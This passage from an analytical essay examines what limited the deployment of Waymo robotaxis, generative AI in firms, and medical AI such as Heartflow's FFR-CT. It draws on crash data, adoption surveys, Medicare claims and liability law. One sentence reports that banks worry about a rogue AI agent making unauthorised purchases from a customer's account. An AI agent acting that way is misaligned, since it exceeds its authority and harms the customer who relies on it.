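The totals can't show whether the extra empty driving came from cars preparing for new areas or cars waiting for passengers. Empty driving rose by about 4.3 million miles over the quarter, or 47,000 miles a day. By a rough calculation, 200 cars preparing for new areas could account for all of it if each drove 235 miles a day. So could the whole California fleet of roughly 2,300 cars, if each drove an extra 20 miles a day while waiting for passengers. The commission redacts the number of trips in each tract, so outsiders can't tell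 which happened. The partial return of the freeways could also have added empty miles by leaving cars in the wrong places.

Knowing where the empty miles were driven would help most in explaining them. If they were mainly in San Francisco and Los Angeles, where the service was already open, weak demand would be the more likely explanation. Data on waiting times and fares would also help, because a company with too many cars should be able to pick people up faster and would have a reason to cut prices.

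The filing also shows that remote staff had to assist stopped cars 161,824 times, or about four times per 100 rides and once every 200 miles. The rate per mile did not change from the previous quarter. Since remote help grows with miles rather than rides, Waymo pays for it on empty journeys too.

### How safe the cars are

Crash rates help show when permission, rather than software, could have become the limit on deployment. If the cars were already safer than human drivers, a regulator who kept them off ordinary streets was delaying a capable system.

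The evidence for robotaxi safety on surface streets is good. Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, compared 56.7 million driverless Waymo miles with human crash rates in the same cities and estimated that Waymo had about 85% fewer crashes involving suspected serious injuries, although such crashes are rare and the margin of error was wide. The researchers work for Waymo, but their crash counts come largely from reports that companies must file with the federal government, so others can check them more easily. The R Street Institute's *Robotaxis Make Headway in California* notes that a separate comparison conducted with the insurer Swiss Re, using a baseline of about 500,000 claims, also found far fewer injury and damage claims.

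Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison between Waymo and human drivers. The California Senate Transportation Committee's *Autonomous Vehicles in California* (2026) repeats a claim that two deaths in 127 million Waymo miles is nearly double the human rate, while noting that the difference is not statistically significant. Even apart from significance, "nearly double" seems too high, because Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, which would give 1.5 deaths over the same distance. A fleet with that death rate would have two or more deaths in 127 million miles about 45% of the time.

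None of this shows that the cars were safe on freeways, because Waymo's comparisons cover surface streets. Cars with an excellent record on surface streets can still drive into construction zones on freeways. By about 2025, safety was therefore no longer a good reason to keep Waymo off city streets like those where it already operated, but it was still a good reason to restrict freeway driving. The record also provides little evidence about safety in snow.

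### Whether people would ride

Surveys suggest widespread distrust of self-driving cars. In 2025, the American Automobile Association found that only 13% of US drivers would trust riding in one, up from 9% a year earlier, and about six in ten said they were afraid to. People who have tried a robotaxi are much more positive. In a 2024 survey by the research firm J.D. Power, about three quarters of riders had confidence in fully automated cars, compared with about a fifth of the general public.

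Riding in a robotaxi may create some trust, but people who already trust the cars are also more likely to try them. To measure the effect of a ride, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after, and preferably choose at random who gets the ride.

Even if only 13% of adults were willing to ride in robotaxis, a small fleet would have plenty of customers. The Bay Area has about six million adults. If 13% of them each rode twice a month, they would take about 1.56 million rides a month, more than Waymo provided in all of California in September 2026. Distrust could therefore limit robotaxi use in the long run even if it doesn't today.

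Waymo's business figures support this. Requests for its California rides rose by 40% in the last quarter of 2025, and it fulfilled 95.5% of them, according to Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*. Its rides cost more on average than trips with human drivers on Uber or Lyft, Inquisitr reports, and passengers would be unlikely to pay extra to ride in cars they distrusted.

Opposition has had more influence through politics. San Diego's transit agency and its taxi committee asked the commission to reject Waymo's expansion. They feared that stalled cars would block trolley tracks and that taxi drivers would lose their jobs, and the agency wanted local governments to have a say. The commission ruled that it could not consider these policy objections in that process, since California gives cities no veto. It had also received letters of support from 29 organisations and individuals. In Boston,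 the city council heard similar concerns about jobs while considering its own rules. A forecaster should therefore consider who can block a service as well as how many people would use it.

### Cars, depots and money

If cost was the limit, we would expect companies to leave approved territory unserved, and Waymo has done so since August 2026. It needs somewhere to charge and clean its cars before it can serve a new county. The Registry's *Waymo Wins Approval for Six-County Southern California Expansion* reports that approval of the larger territory created new demand for depots and charging sites across Southern California. But Waymo also wants to test its software in each new place, so a lack of service in a county doesn't prove that a depot is missing there.

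The evidence on operating costs is clearer. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost more than five times its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The loss included spending on research and new cities, so it does not show what an ordinary ride costs. Miles driven without passengers also add to the cost of each ride. If Goldman Sachs's estimate of 85 cents a mile for depreciation and insurance applies to every mile, with or without passengers, those two costs came to about $1.44 per passenger mile in the second quarter and $1.63 in the third.

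Cheaper cars should help. Waymo's newer Ojai has 13 cameras and four lidars (laser sensors that measure distance), down from 29 cameras and five lidars on its Jaguars. Baidu said its RT6 robotaxi cost less than $30,000 to make, a small fraction of the usual estimates for the Jaguar. Yet Baidu hasn't pulled far ahead of Waymo, as it should have if vehicle cost were the main limit everywhere. Fares in Wuhan are also much lower, however, so a cheap car there doesn't guarantee a profit.

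Companies also needed enough money to keep going until their software improved. Ford stopped funding its self-driving partner Argo AI in 2022 because it thought profitable driverless cars were still a long way off, and GM gave up on robotaxis two years later. Both had permission to keep testing. Unreliable software made the business expensive, and because of that expense they ended work that might have made the software reliable.

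### The binding limit in each period

The table gives the probable binding bottleneck in each period.

| Period and place | Most likely limit | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, 2018 to 2020 | Software | High |
| Texas and Florida, until about 2022 | Software | High |
| San Francisco, December 2022 to August 2023 | Permission to charge fares | Moderate |
| San Francisco, August 2023 to mid-2024 | Waymo's caution or a shortage of cars | Low |
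| Established cities, mid-2024 to 2026 | Number of cars and their cost | Low |
| New California counties, mid-2026 | Permission, then depots and local testing | Moderate |
| Freeways, from May 2026 | Software | High |
| New York and Boston, 2025 and early 2026 | Permission | Moderate |

The high ratings all come from cases where one limit was absent or a company documented the fault. Arizona's law did not stop Waymo from removing its safety drivers, and Waymo described the defect that took its cars off the freeways. The low ratings reflect missing data. Waymo does not publish its waiting times, its cost per ride or the number of finished cars waiting for a depot. Without these, outsiders cannot tell whether Waymo lacked cars in 2025 or chose to add them slowly while it checked their safety.

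The table also leaves out any effect that restrictions on driving had on how fast the software improved. That effect was probably small for Waymo, which could test freely in Arizona, but it could be larger for a company that wanted to train its software to drive in Manhattan.

Up to about 2023, a forecaster of the national total would have gained most from a better estimate of when the software would be reliable enough to run without a driver. Permits were more useful for local forecasts. In January 2026, it was public information that Waymo needed the commission's approval to charge for rides in San Diego, and that the three earlier decisions had taken between 42 and 241 days. Counting from Waymo's application, a forecaster could have expected a decision between 11 March and 26 September, and the approval came on 14 August.

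## Generative AI: predicted exposure against measured use

Chatbots need far fewer complements than robotaxis, so forecasts based on capability alone should be more accurate for generative AI than they were for driverless cars. Most such forecasts for generative AI rely on *exposure*, the share of an occupation's work that a machine could do or speed up.

### How exposure measures work

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, of Oxford University, published the best-known early estimate of exposure to automation in 2013. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they judged whether machines could do each of 70 occupations. They trained a statistical model to predict those judgements from how much each occupation required abilities such as finger dexterity, originality and negotiation, and applied it to 702 occupations. They concluded that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation,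 perhaps within a decade or two. That figure depends heavily on treating all jobs in an occupation as alike. In 2016, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn instead used what individual workers said they did in their jobs, and put the share at 9%.

Tyna Eloundou and colleagues adapted the idea to language models in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), rating occupations task by task. As Anthropic explains in a March 2026 report on the labour market, a task scores 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if that would take extra software built on the model, and 0 otherwise. If four of an occupation's ten tasks score 1, four score 0.5 and two score 0, its exposure is 60%. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that models could affect at least a tenth of tasks for about 80% of US workers, and at least half for about 19%.

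The score of 0.5 makes a rough allowance for one complement, the extra software, but includes no estimate of when anyone will build it. A forecaster who wants to predict deployment has to add the dates. Similar attempts have gone badly before. Anthropic notes that a prominent study classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to offshoring, yet most of them had healthy employment growth a decade later. The US government's forecasts of employment by occupation have usually got the direction right, but they have added little to a straight-line extension of past trends.

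### How far use falls short of exposure

Anthropic compared Eloundou's scores with records of what people ask its Claude models to do. In computer and mathematical occupations, predicted exposure was 94%, but Claude covered only 33% of the tasks. Coverage reached 75% for computer programmers. Occupations with no coverage, such as cooks and lifeguards, employed 30% of workers.

The gap of 61 percentage points is only a rough guide to how much AI could do but doesn't. Anthropic's records leave out the use of other companies' models. Tasks that people do together with Claude also count only half, so an occupation whose workers used it for every task, but never handed one over completely, would score 50%. But a task counts as covered once it appears often enough in work-related use, even if most people in the occupation still do it without AI.

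Exposure was much better at predicting which tasks people would use AI for. Tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had scored above zero accounted for 97% of the Claude use that Anthropic observed. However, authorising prescription refills had a full score but never appeared in Anthropic's data. The reason might be the law, the need for a pharmacist's software, or a weakness in the model. The gap between exposure and use includes the effects of all three, so it doesn't measure how much complements alone hold AI back.

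Part of the gap may exist because exposure measures overstate what AI can do. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a survey asking about 9,700 Claude users how much of their work AI could do. Their answers generally fell between observed coverage and theoretical exposure. But the survey asked what AI could do entirely on its own, which is a stricter test than whether it could double a worker's speed. More than a third of these users expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year, though this is a forecast of capability rather than use.

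### How many firms use AI

Estimates of AI adoption vary widely depending on who is surveyed. The US Census Bureau surveys a large sample of businesses every two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% said they had recently used AI to produce goods or services, and about 10% said so in late 2025 (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026). In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about use in any business function, which includes simple tasks like drafting emails. The figure jumped to 17.3% that month and reached 24.6% in early October 2026, according to a chart of the Bureau's data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

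Large firms are more likely to use AI, so weighting firms by employment raises the measured adoption rate. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when weighted by employment. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) shows that workers report still more use, perhaps partly because some use AI when their employer hasn't adopted it. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares two sources with higher figures, and *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries.

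| Who counts as a user | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI in any business function | November 2025 | 17.3% |
| The same | Early October 2026 | 24.6% |
| The same, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| US workers using generative AI for work | November 2025 | About 41% |
| Customers of the payments company Ramp that paid for AI | September 2026 | 55.9% |
| Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia, according to executives | Published February 2026 | 69% |
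| Organisations of McKinsey's survey respondents | May to June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

A forecast of "AI adoption" could thus be right or wrong by a factor of three or more depending on which survey is used to judge it. St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes Ramp's figure as covering "all businesses", but the Census figure is less than half as high, which suggests that Ramp's customers are not typical. Over a third of McKinsey's respondents work at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. The Census figures are the best guide to firms in general, although they may soon become harder to compare. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) reports that, following an executive order, the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI" since 19 October 2026.

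The change of wording in 2025 affected the measured level of use much more than the speed of adoption. Under both wordings, the log-odds of use rose by about 0.5 a year. If every firm eventually adopts AI, a logistic curve with that slope takes between eight and nine years to go from 10% to 90%. That is faster than most innovations that economists have studied, which took 15 to 30 years, but much slower than the growth of chatbot use among individuals.

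The Census Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months. Their forecasts presumably take account of complements, since firms know something about their own staff, data and lawyers. TechInformed summarises a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that compared these forecasts with later use. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. The forecasts from late 2025 were much closer, with over 20% of firms expecting to use AI and just over 21% using it in the second quarter of 2026. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that forecasts were similarly accurate for the first half of 2025.

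A simple curve predicted the latest period as well as firms' own forecasts did. The curve starts at 17.3% in November 2025, follows the slope of the older series, and gives about 21% six months later. Firms' knowledge of their own circumstances gave them no obvious advantage, though a single six-month period is a weak test.

### Why individuals adopted so quickly

In the best-known comparison of generative AI with earlier technologies, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed US adults and measured each technology's spread from the launch of its first mass-market product. They found that generative AI had spread faster than the PC or the internet when they counted use at home and at work together, but only about as fast as the PC when they counted use at work alone.

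Adoption of generative AI, as distinct from its deployment, grew quickly worldwide. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, or about one person in seven. ChatGPT had 100 million in 2023.

*Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) fitted Gompertz curves to the growth of language models, mobile phones, PCs and electric vehicles. Growth in language models came earliest, without the usual slow start. But the language-model figures count everyone who spoke a language covered by a ready-to-use conversational model between 2020 and 2024. When a developer releases a model in Hindi, hundreds of millions of people are counted at once, even if none of them has tried it. A fair comparison would count everyone within range of a phone mast, whether or not they owned a phone. The result shows how quickly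 developers made models available, and is poor evidence of how quickly people adopted them.

The other two findings are evidence against the view that people would take decades to start using AI, but a complement-based model also predicts rapid adoption here. By the end of 2022, most of ChatGPT's potential users had a phone or computer, a browser and an internet connection. The basic version was free, and people who wanted more could pay with a card they already had. In the threshold model, almost everyone's cost of adopting was therefore close to zero. By contrast, early PC buyers had to pay for the machine, and early internet users often needed a computer and a modem.

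This explanation came after ChatGPT's success, so it deserves less credit than a forecast would. But it also implies something forecasters can check: AI should spread more slowly wherever an organisation has to change before anyone can use it. The difference between home and work in Bick, Blandin and Deming's comparison fits this. *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs* (Bharier, Etheridge and Morais, 2026), which uses a survey of nearly 700 small and medium British firms, fits it too. Over half of the firms used AI in early 2026, up from about a third in 2025, but only about one in ten had a system tailored to its own operations. These figures don't rule out an explanation based only on capability, since tailored systems may need more reliable models.

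### Skills, rules and management

If complements matter, firms that already have them should adopt AI sooner. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with a Eurostat survey of enterprises, comparing 24 industries in 15 EU countries from 2021 to 2025. One of their measures, the share of firms using at least three kinds of AI (such as text mining and speech recognition), rose from about 3% to 15%. They removed average differences between countries, industries and years, so their results depend on cases where, for instance, Danish builders use more AI than we would expect from the averages for Denmark and for the building trade.

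The table shows how far this share differs, in standard deviations, when each factor is one standard deviation higher.

| Factor | 2021 to 2025 | 2025 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Computing skills and training | +0.20 | +0.24 |
| Organisational capital, mainly investment in managerial skills | +0.18 | +0.47 |
| Obstacles that firms report | −0.14 | −0.15 |
| Strict hiring and firing rules, in industries with high staff turnover | −0.54 | −0.70 |
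| Anticompetitive rules in supplier industries | −0.08 | −0.11 |

The result for supplier industries is borderline for the whole period and indistinguishable from zero in 2025. The result for hiring and firing rules is stronger. It is also plausible, since a firm that can't easily change its workforce has less to gain from reorganising around AI. Cette and colleagues also found less AI use where digital markets were more tightly regulated, but they call this only indicative because countries' scores barely differed. The study supports including labour law in a forecast, but it doesn't estimate the effect of the EU's AI Act, because none of the rules it covers is about AI itself.

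Firms' complaints suggest that the main obstacle to using AI moved from law to skills in 2025, though the evidence is thin. Averaged over 2021 to 2024, industries where more firms cited legal uncertainty, ethics or privacy used less AI, while complaints about expertise, data and incompatible systems had no clear link to use. In 2025 the pattern reversed. But a firm may discover that its data are poor only when it tries to use AI, in which case adoption causes the complaint. The complaints grouped with expertise and data also include one that AI isn't useful for the business, which could be a judgement about capability.

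Comparisons between industries can't show which firms adopt AI. *More than just plug and play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared the management scores of 1,292 British firms in a 2020 official survey with their use of AI in 2023. The score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how systematically a firm tracks performance, sets targets, solves problems and promotes staff. The slides from a September talk, *More than Just Plug & Play* (2026), report coefficients between 0.254 and 0.279 for this score. A firm scoring one standard deviation (0.163) higher was about 4 to 4.5 percentage points more likely to use AI, in a sample where about a third of firms did. Given the standard error, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 7 points.

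Better-run firms might adopt every technology sooner, not just AI. Coyle and colleagues reply that, with the same controls, the score did not predict the use of robots, specialised equipment or specialised software. It did predict the use of cloud computing, though less strongly than AI use. This check is good but not decisive, because about 70% of the firms surveyed already used specialised software, and well-run firms might have adopted it earlier than others, years before the survey. Coyle and colleagues acknowledge that AI's newness may explain part of the difference.

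The sample also leaves out the half of respondents who said AI was not applicable to their business. Some of them were surely right, but a badly run firm may be less likely to notice what AI could do for it. Excluding such firms would make management look less important than it is.

Even if the effect is entirely causal, knowing a firm's score would only slightly improve a forecaster's guess about whether it had adopted AI. Firms that used AI had an average score of 0.610, and those that did not had an average of 0.586.

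Firm size is a better predictor of AI use. The table shows the UK figures from Coyle's slides alongside the US Census figures that Willison charted, although the two surveys ask different questions.

| Employees | UK firms using AI, 2025 | US firms using AI, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 24.3% | 21% to 23% |
| 10 to 49 | 27.2% | 22% to 24% |
| 50 to 99 | 35.6% | 27.9% |
| 100 to 249 | 38.2% | 33.5% |
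| 250 or more | 44.4% | 40.7% |

Large firms have more specialists and more data, so this pattern is consistent with complements. It could also be partly arithmetic. If each department has an independent 5% chance of using AI, a firm with ten departments has a 40% chance of counting as a user, compared with 5% for a firm with one, even if the larger firm's departments are no better suited to AI.

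### Wide but shallow

Economists told Kevin Warsh of the Federal Reserve in November 2026 that AI use was "wide but shallow", according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026). Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) described it in almost the same way in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, based on a survey of US executives.

Yotzov and colleagues found that more than two thirds of the executives they surveyed used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. If the 41% of US workers who used generative AI for work also used it for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week, it would have assisted with about 1.5% of all work hours. This is only a rough illustration, since executives are not typical workers, but it falls within the earlier estimate of 0.5% to 3.5% for August 2024.

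Nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Reorganisation may explain some of the missing gain, because it takes effort now and raises measured productivity only later, a pattern called the productivity J-curve. But the executives' forecast could equally be wrong. Baslandze and colleagues found that measured gains were already smaller than the gains executives perceived.

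Shallow use is least plausible as an explanation in software, because programmers use AI heavily. Yet Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match. Weak-link theory predicts this pattern if people still have to decide what to build, then review and test it. For example, if coding takes 36% of the time needed for a release, making coding 2.8 times as fast allows 30% more releases when the other work takes as long as before.

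Managers elsewhere describe similar problems. Executives told Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, that they might have to redesign entire workflows to get much from AI, and one had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what it had bought. Rob Hornby, who jointly runs the consulting firm AlixPartners, said that anyone who might be liable "is just stopping the activity", and banks worry about paying for purchases that a rogue AI agent makes from a customer's account. These are anecdotes, and Hornby's firm earns money by helping companies with workflow changes, but they suggest that liability matters more when AI acts for a customer than when it drafts an email.

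### Computing power and memory

Using AI agents all day takes far more computing power than trying a chatbot, and the data centres that supply it need scarce chips. Android Authority reported in December 2026 that the market research company IDC estimated that AI orders and supply agreements take up about half of the world's available memory capacity.

The falling cost of AI has the opposite effect. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. In one example, the cost of answering a question on a PhD-level science test at 75% accuracy fell from about 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. If people kept giving AI the same work, savings this large would soon make a chip shortage irrelevant.

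But people move on to harder work. Anthropic's June report measures each conversation's computing use in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A typical explanation used about a fifth as many tokens as the median conversation, and building an app used more than three times as many. Someone who moves from asking for explanations to building apps therefore needs at least 15 times as many tokens per conversation, slightly more than a year's fall in cost would offset. A shortage of computing should therefore limit how intensively people use AI long before it limits how many people use it. Signs of this would be higher prices or tighter limits for the heaviest users while the number of casual users kept growing.

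Chip production is fairly easy to predict a year or two ahead, because factories take years to build. How much useful work each chip will do is much less certain. If a forecast assumed that costs would fall 13-fold a year and they fell only 6.5-fold, it would overstate the work a fixed budget could buy by a factor of two after one year and four after two, even if it predicted memory production perfectly.

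The memory shortage could also slow adoption by making phones more expensive. IDC expects companies to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. People who already own a phone can keep using chatbots on it, but many of the next billion users would need to buy a cheap one first. An S-curve fitted to chatbot users up to 2026 would not account for phones becoming harder to get.

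## Approval, liability and insurance: the case of medical AI

Unlike someone trying a chatbot, a hospital that wants AI to analyse heart scans needs a product that regulators have cleared, a way to charge for it, the right scanner, a connection to its records and doctors who will act on the results. If only one of these were missing, supplying it should quickly increase use.

### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

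In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most. The economist Joshua Gans, who attended, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice.

Hinton's advice against training radiologists was bad. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active US radiologists has grown by about 10% in ten years. Their average pay rose 9% in a year to $571,000 in 2025. The Mayo Clinic employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016, according to *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* (Radiology Business). Training takes five or six years, so a doctor who ignored Hinton and started in 2016 would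 have finished during a shortage.

Hinton's prediction about radiologists is hard to score. He said in 2025 that he had meant only analyzing images. Radiologists also advise other doctors, monitor patients and carry out procedures, and demand for scans has risen as Americans have aged. A hospital could use AI on every scan and still hire more radiologists, so headcount is a poor measure of how much work AI does.

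Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, and Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. That rule would have kept radiologists employed however good the software became. But it matters only once software can work without the physician, and there is little evidence that it can. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) summarises the state of the evidence in its title. Hinton's forecast may have failed because of missing capability, missing complements or both.

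### One heart test, step by step

FFR-CT is a better case for separating the steps because it was the first AI software that Medicare paid for, and its insurance claims leave a record. It uses a CT scan to estimate how much a narrowed artery restricts blood flow to the heart, which doctors otherwise measure by threading a wire into the artery. Heartflow is the only supplier.

The FDA cleared Heartflow's coronary diagnostic software for sale in 2014, according to Fierce Biotech's *Coronary AI diagnostic developer Heartflow files $100M IPO*. *Artificial Intelligence in Medicare* (Zink, Boone and colleagues, 2024) gives 2016, which may refer to a later version. Medicare began paying hospitals for the software in 2018, about four years after the earlier clearance date.

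Once payment began, use grew quickly from almost nothing. Zink and colleagues counted 1,083 Medicare claims in 2018 and 12,363 in 2022. The number of hospitals billing for the test rose from 66 to 323, and claims per billing hospital rose from about 16 to 38. Both adoption and intensity of use therefore contributed. But over the whole period, only 2.2% of the patients who had the underlying scan to diagnose heart disease also had the AI analysis. (Many of the others would not have needed it, because their scans were clearly normal.)

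Hospitals also needed a CT scanner with enough detectors to make a three-dimensional image of the heart. About 43% of short-term hospitals performed such scans, and 17% of those billed Medicare for FFR-CT, or about 7% of all short-term hospitals. If every hospital had performed the scans and the same 17% had used the software, adoption would have risen from 7% to 17%. If instead every hospital already performing the scans had used the software, adoption would have risen to 43%. By this rough calculation, the decision to buy and use the software limited adoption more than the scanner did. Hospitals that didn't perform the scans tended to be smaller, so fewer than 17% of them might have used the software even if they had.

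Integration with records looks like a smaller obstacle here. The hospital sends its scan to Heartflow over the internet, a Heartflow technician runs the analysis, and the result comes back within a few hours. A billing code also helps, because a service with a code can pass through a hospital's existing records and claims systems without new integration, according to *How CPT® codes pave the path for AI in clinical practice*, from the American Medical Association, the doctors' association that issues the codes.

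Doctors who adopted the test seem to have relied on it. Anna Zink told NIHCM's *Research Insights* that they moved away from invasive testing. However, spending per newly diagnosed patient rose. A trial that AJMC (2026) reported in August found that the test safely avoids unnecessary invasive procedures.

Several other obstacles fell after 2018. Cardiologists' societies included the test in their 2021 guidelines on chest pain, and Medicare extended payment to physicians in 2022. In January 2024 the test moved from temporary billing codes to a permanent one, AuntMinnie reports. Medicare then raised what it pays hospitals for the underlying scan from $175 to about $357 (Cardiovascular Business, *Heartflow, a leader in AI-powered imaging evaluations, files for IPO*). Heartflow had 1,465 US accounts at the end of 2025 (Heartflow, 2026), and its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was 41% higher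 than a year earlier (Cardiovascular Business, *Heartflow reports significant revenue growth as CCTA sees wider adoption*). These changes came too close together for the company's totals to show how much each contributed.

Heartflow's second product gives a slightly cleaner comparison. It measures the plaque in the arteries from the same scan, so existing customers already had the scanner, the supplier and the connection. Only 489 accounts, a third of the total, had it at the end of 2025. Medicare payment was inconsistent because four of the seven contractors that run its claims had agreed to a common coverage policy while the others decided case by case, according to Cardiovascular Business' *CMS updates Medicare coverage for AI-powered coronary plaque assessments*. The permanent billing code took effect only in January 2026. But the product was also newer, and might have had fewer users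 regardless of what Medicare paid.

### Many devices, few claims

The same pattern appears across medical AI. The FDA had cleared 1,357 AI devices by the count of Abulibdeh and colleagues, but insurers' records show little use of them. The most recent national claims figures are for 2023. The table draws on three studies:

- Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries*, which covers the whole of Medicare.
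- A study of radiologists' claims, which Morton, in *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims*, summarises.
- Zhang, Jin and colleagues, in *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, who used a large database of privately insured adults.

| AI services | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All of Medicare | 4,135 | 157,956 |
| Billed to Medicare by radiologists | 1,507 | 53,586 |
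| Of those, paid | 424 | 17,014 |
| Privately insured adults | 335 | 6,939 |

Use is growing rapidly but is still rare. About 105,000 people in Medicare, or roughly one in 600, received one of these services in 2023. In the private database, 8,272 of 16 million adults, or about one in 1,900, received one over six years. Use was concentrated in very few products. FFR-CT alone accounted for 75% of the private uses and 91% of the radiologists' paid claims. Much of Medicare's jump in 2023 probably came from a Mayo Clinic trial of software that reads heart tracings, which Manatt links to almost 40,000 recipients.

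Clearance was therefore not what limited the use of most of these devices, since their makers already had it. Payment may have been, but the evidence from billing codes doesn't establish this. Manatt found that the services with the oldest codes had the most use, apart from the one in the Mayo trial. But services with older codes have also had longer to build up use, and the AMA may issue codes first for products that doctors already want. More fundamentally, claims data can't show whether the lack of a code prevents use or only hides it, because researchers find AI in claims by searching for its codes. A program without a code shows no use even if a hospital runs it on every scan, and many programs are built into scanners or installed on hospital computers without a separate charge.

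The radiologists' claims show that a billing code does not guarantee payment. Medicare paid for 32% of the AI services they submitted in 2023, compared with about 78% for 2019 to 2022, calculated by subtracting the 2018 and 2023 figures from the six-year totals. Radiologists also submitted more AI services in 2023 than in the previous five years combined. The researchers could not determine why Medicare refused most of them. Temporary codes may partly explain the refusals. *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* points out that these codes let a hospital record a service without obliging anyone to pay for it. A forecaster who assumed that Medicare payment was settled in 2018 would have missed the refusals in 2023.

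Fierce Healthcare reports that Medicare has created a payment code for software that measures calcium in the heart on chest scans. This could provide a better test of whether lack of payment is holding back adoption. Hospitals already take these scans for other reasons, so they don't need a new scanner. If use rises quickly wherever Medicare pays, payment was probably the main obstacle. If it doesn't, the cost of running a screening programme or doctors' doubts about its value would be a better explanation.

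### Who pays when the AI is wrong

If FFR-CT wrongly suggests that an artery is healthy and the patient has a heart attack, the patient might sue the doctor, the hospital or Heartflow. American courts have decided few such cases. Michelle Mello and Neel Guha, who reviewed the case law in 2024, found only a few dozen decisions about physical injuries involving software of any kind. They also warned that AI companies may use contracts to shift liability onto hospitals.

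Experiments with mock jurors suggest that AI can raise or lower a doctor's legal risk. In 2021 Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose patient had come to harm. Participants were more lenient if the doctor had followed AI advice to give the standard treatment than if the doctor had rejected it. They showed no similar leniency when the doctor had rejected advice to give an unusual treatment.

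Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) described to participants a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI had spotted the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when told how often the AI raised false alarms. Once a hospital installs an AI, every disagreement between it and a doctor can become evidence, which gives doctors a reason to follow the AI but also a reason to oppose buying it. Neither experiment observed what doctors do in practice.

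Liability can also encourage new technology. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found in 2017 that US states that limited doctors' liability later produced fewer patents for medical devices. A plausible reason is that doctors who face less risk of a lawsuit have less reason to buy devices that prevent mistakes. In a later study, they found that liability had the opposite effect on implants. Patenting of implants fell after lawsuits over jaw implants in the early 1990s frightened the suppliers of raw materials, who earned little from implants but could have lost a great deal in court. Patents measure invention rather than adoption, so these studies are only indirect evidence of how fast hospitals take up AI.

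Europe has clarified liability more for the makers of AI than for its users. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier for victims to prove that they had been harmed by someone's fault in developing or using AI. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. The EU did adopt a revised Product Liability Directive in 2024, which explicitly counts software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Under this directive, a patient must show that the software was defective and caused the injury, but not that its maker was careless. A court may presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. National law still determines whether a doctor was negligent to trust the software.

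Forecasters know the date of that change but not whether it will raise or lower adoption. Suppose a program saves a hospital $15 per scan after its fee, and its errors harm one patient in 50,000, at an average cost of $1 million. Harm then averages $20 per scan. If the law is so unclear that only half of the victims win compensation from the hospital, it expects to pay $10 per scan, which is less than it saves, so it buys the program. If a clear rule makes the hospital compensate every victim, it expects to pay $20 and doesn't buy. If the rule instead makes the company that sells the program liable, and the company adds $20 to its price, the hospital still doesn't buy. But if liability leads the company to halve the errors at little expense, the added cost falls to about $10 and the hospital buys.

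Clearer liability can therefore slow adoption by making the adopter pay for harm that patients had borne. A forecaster still has to predict this slowdown, even though in this example it is no loss to society because the original program did more harm than good.

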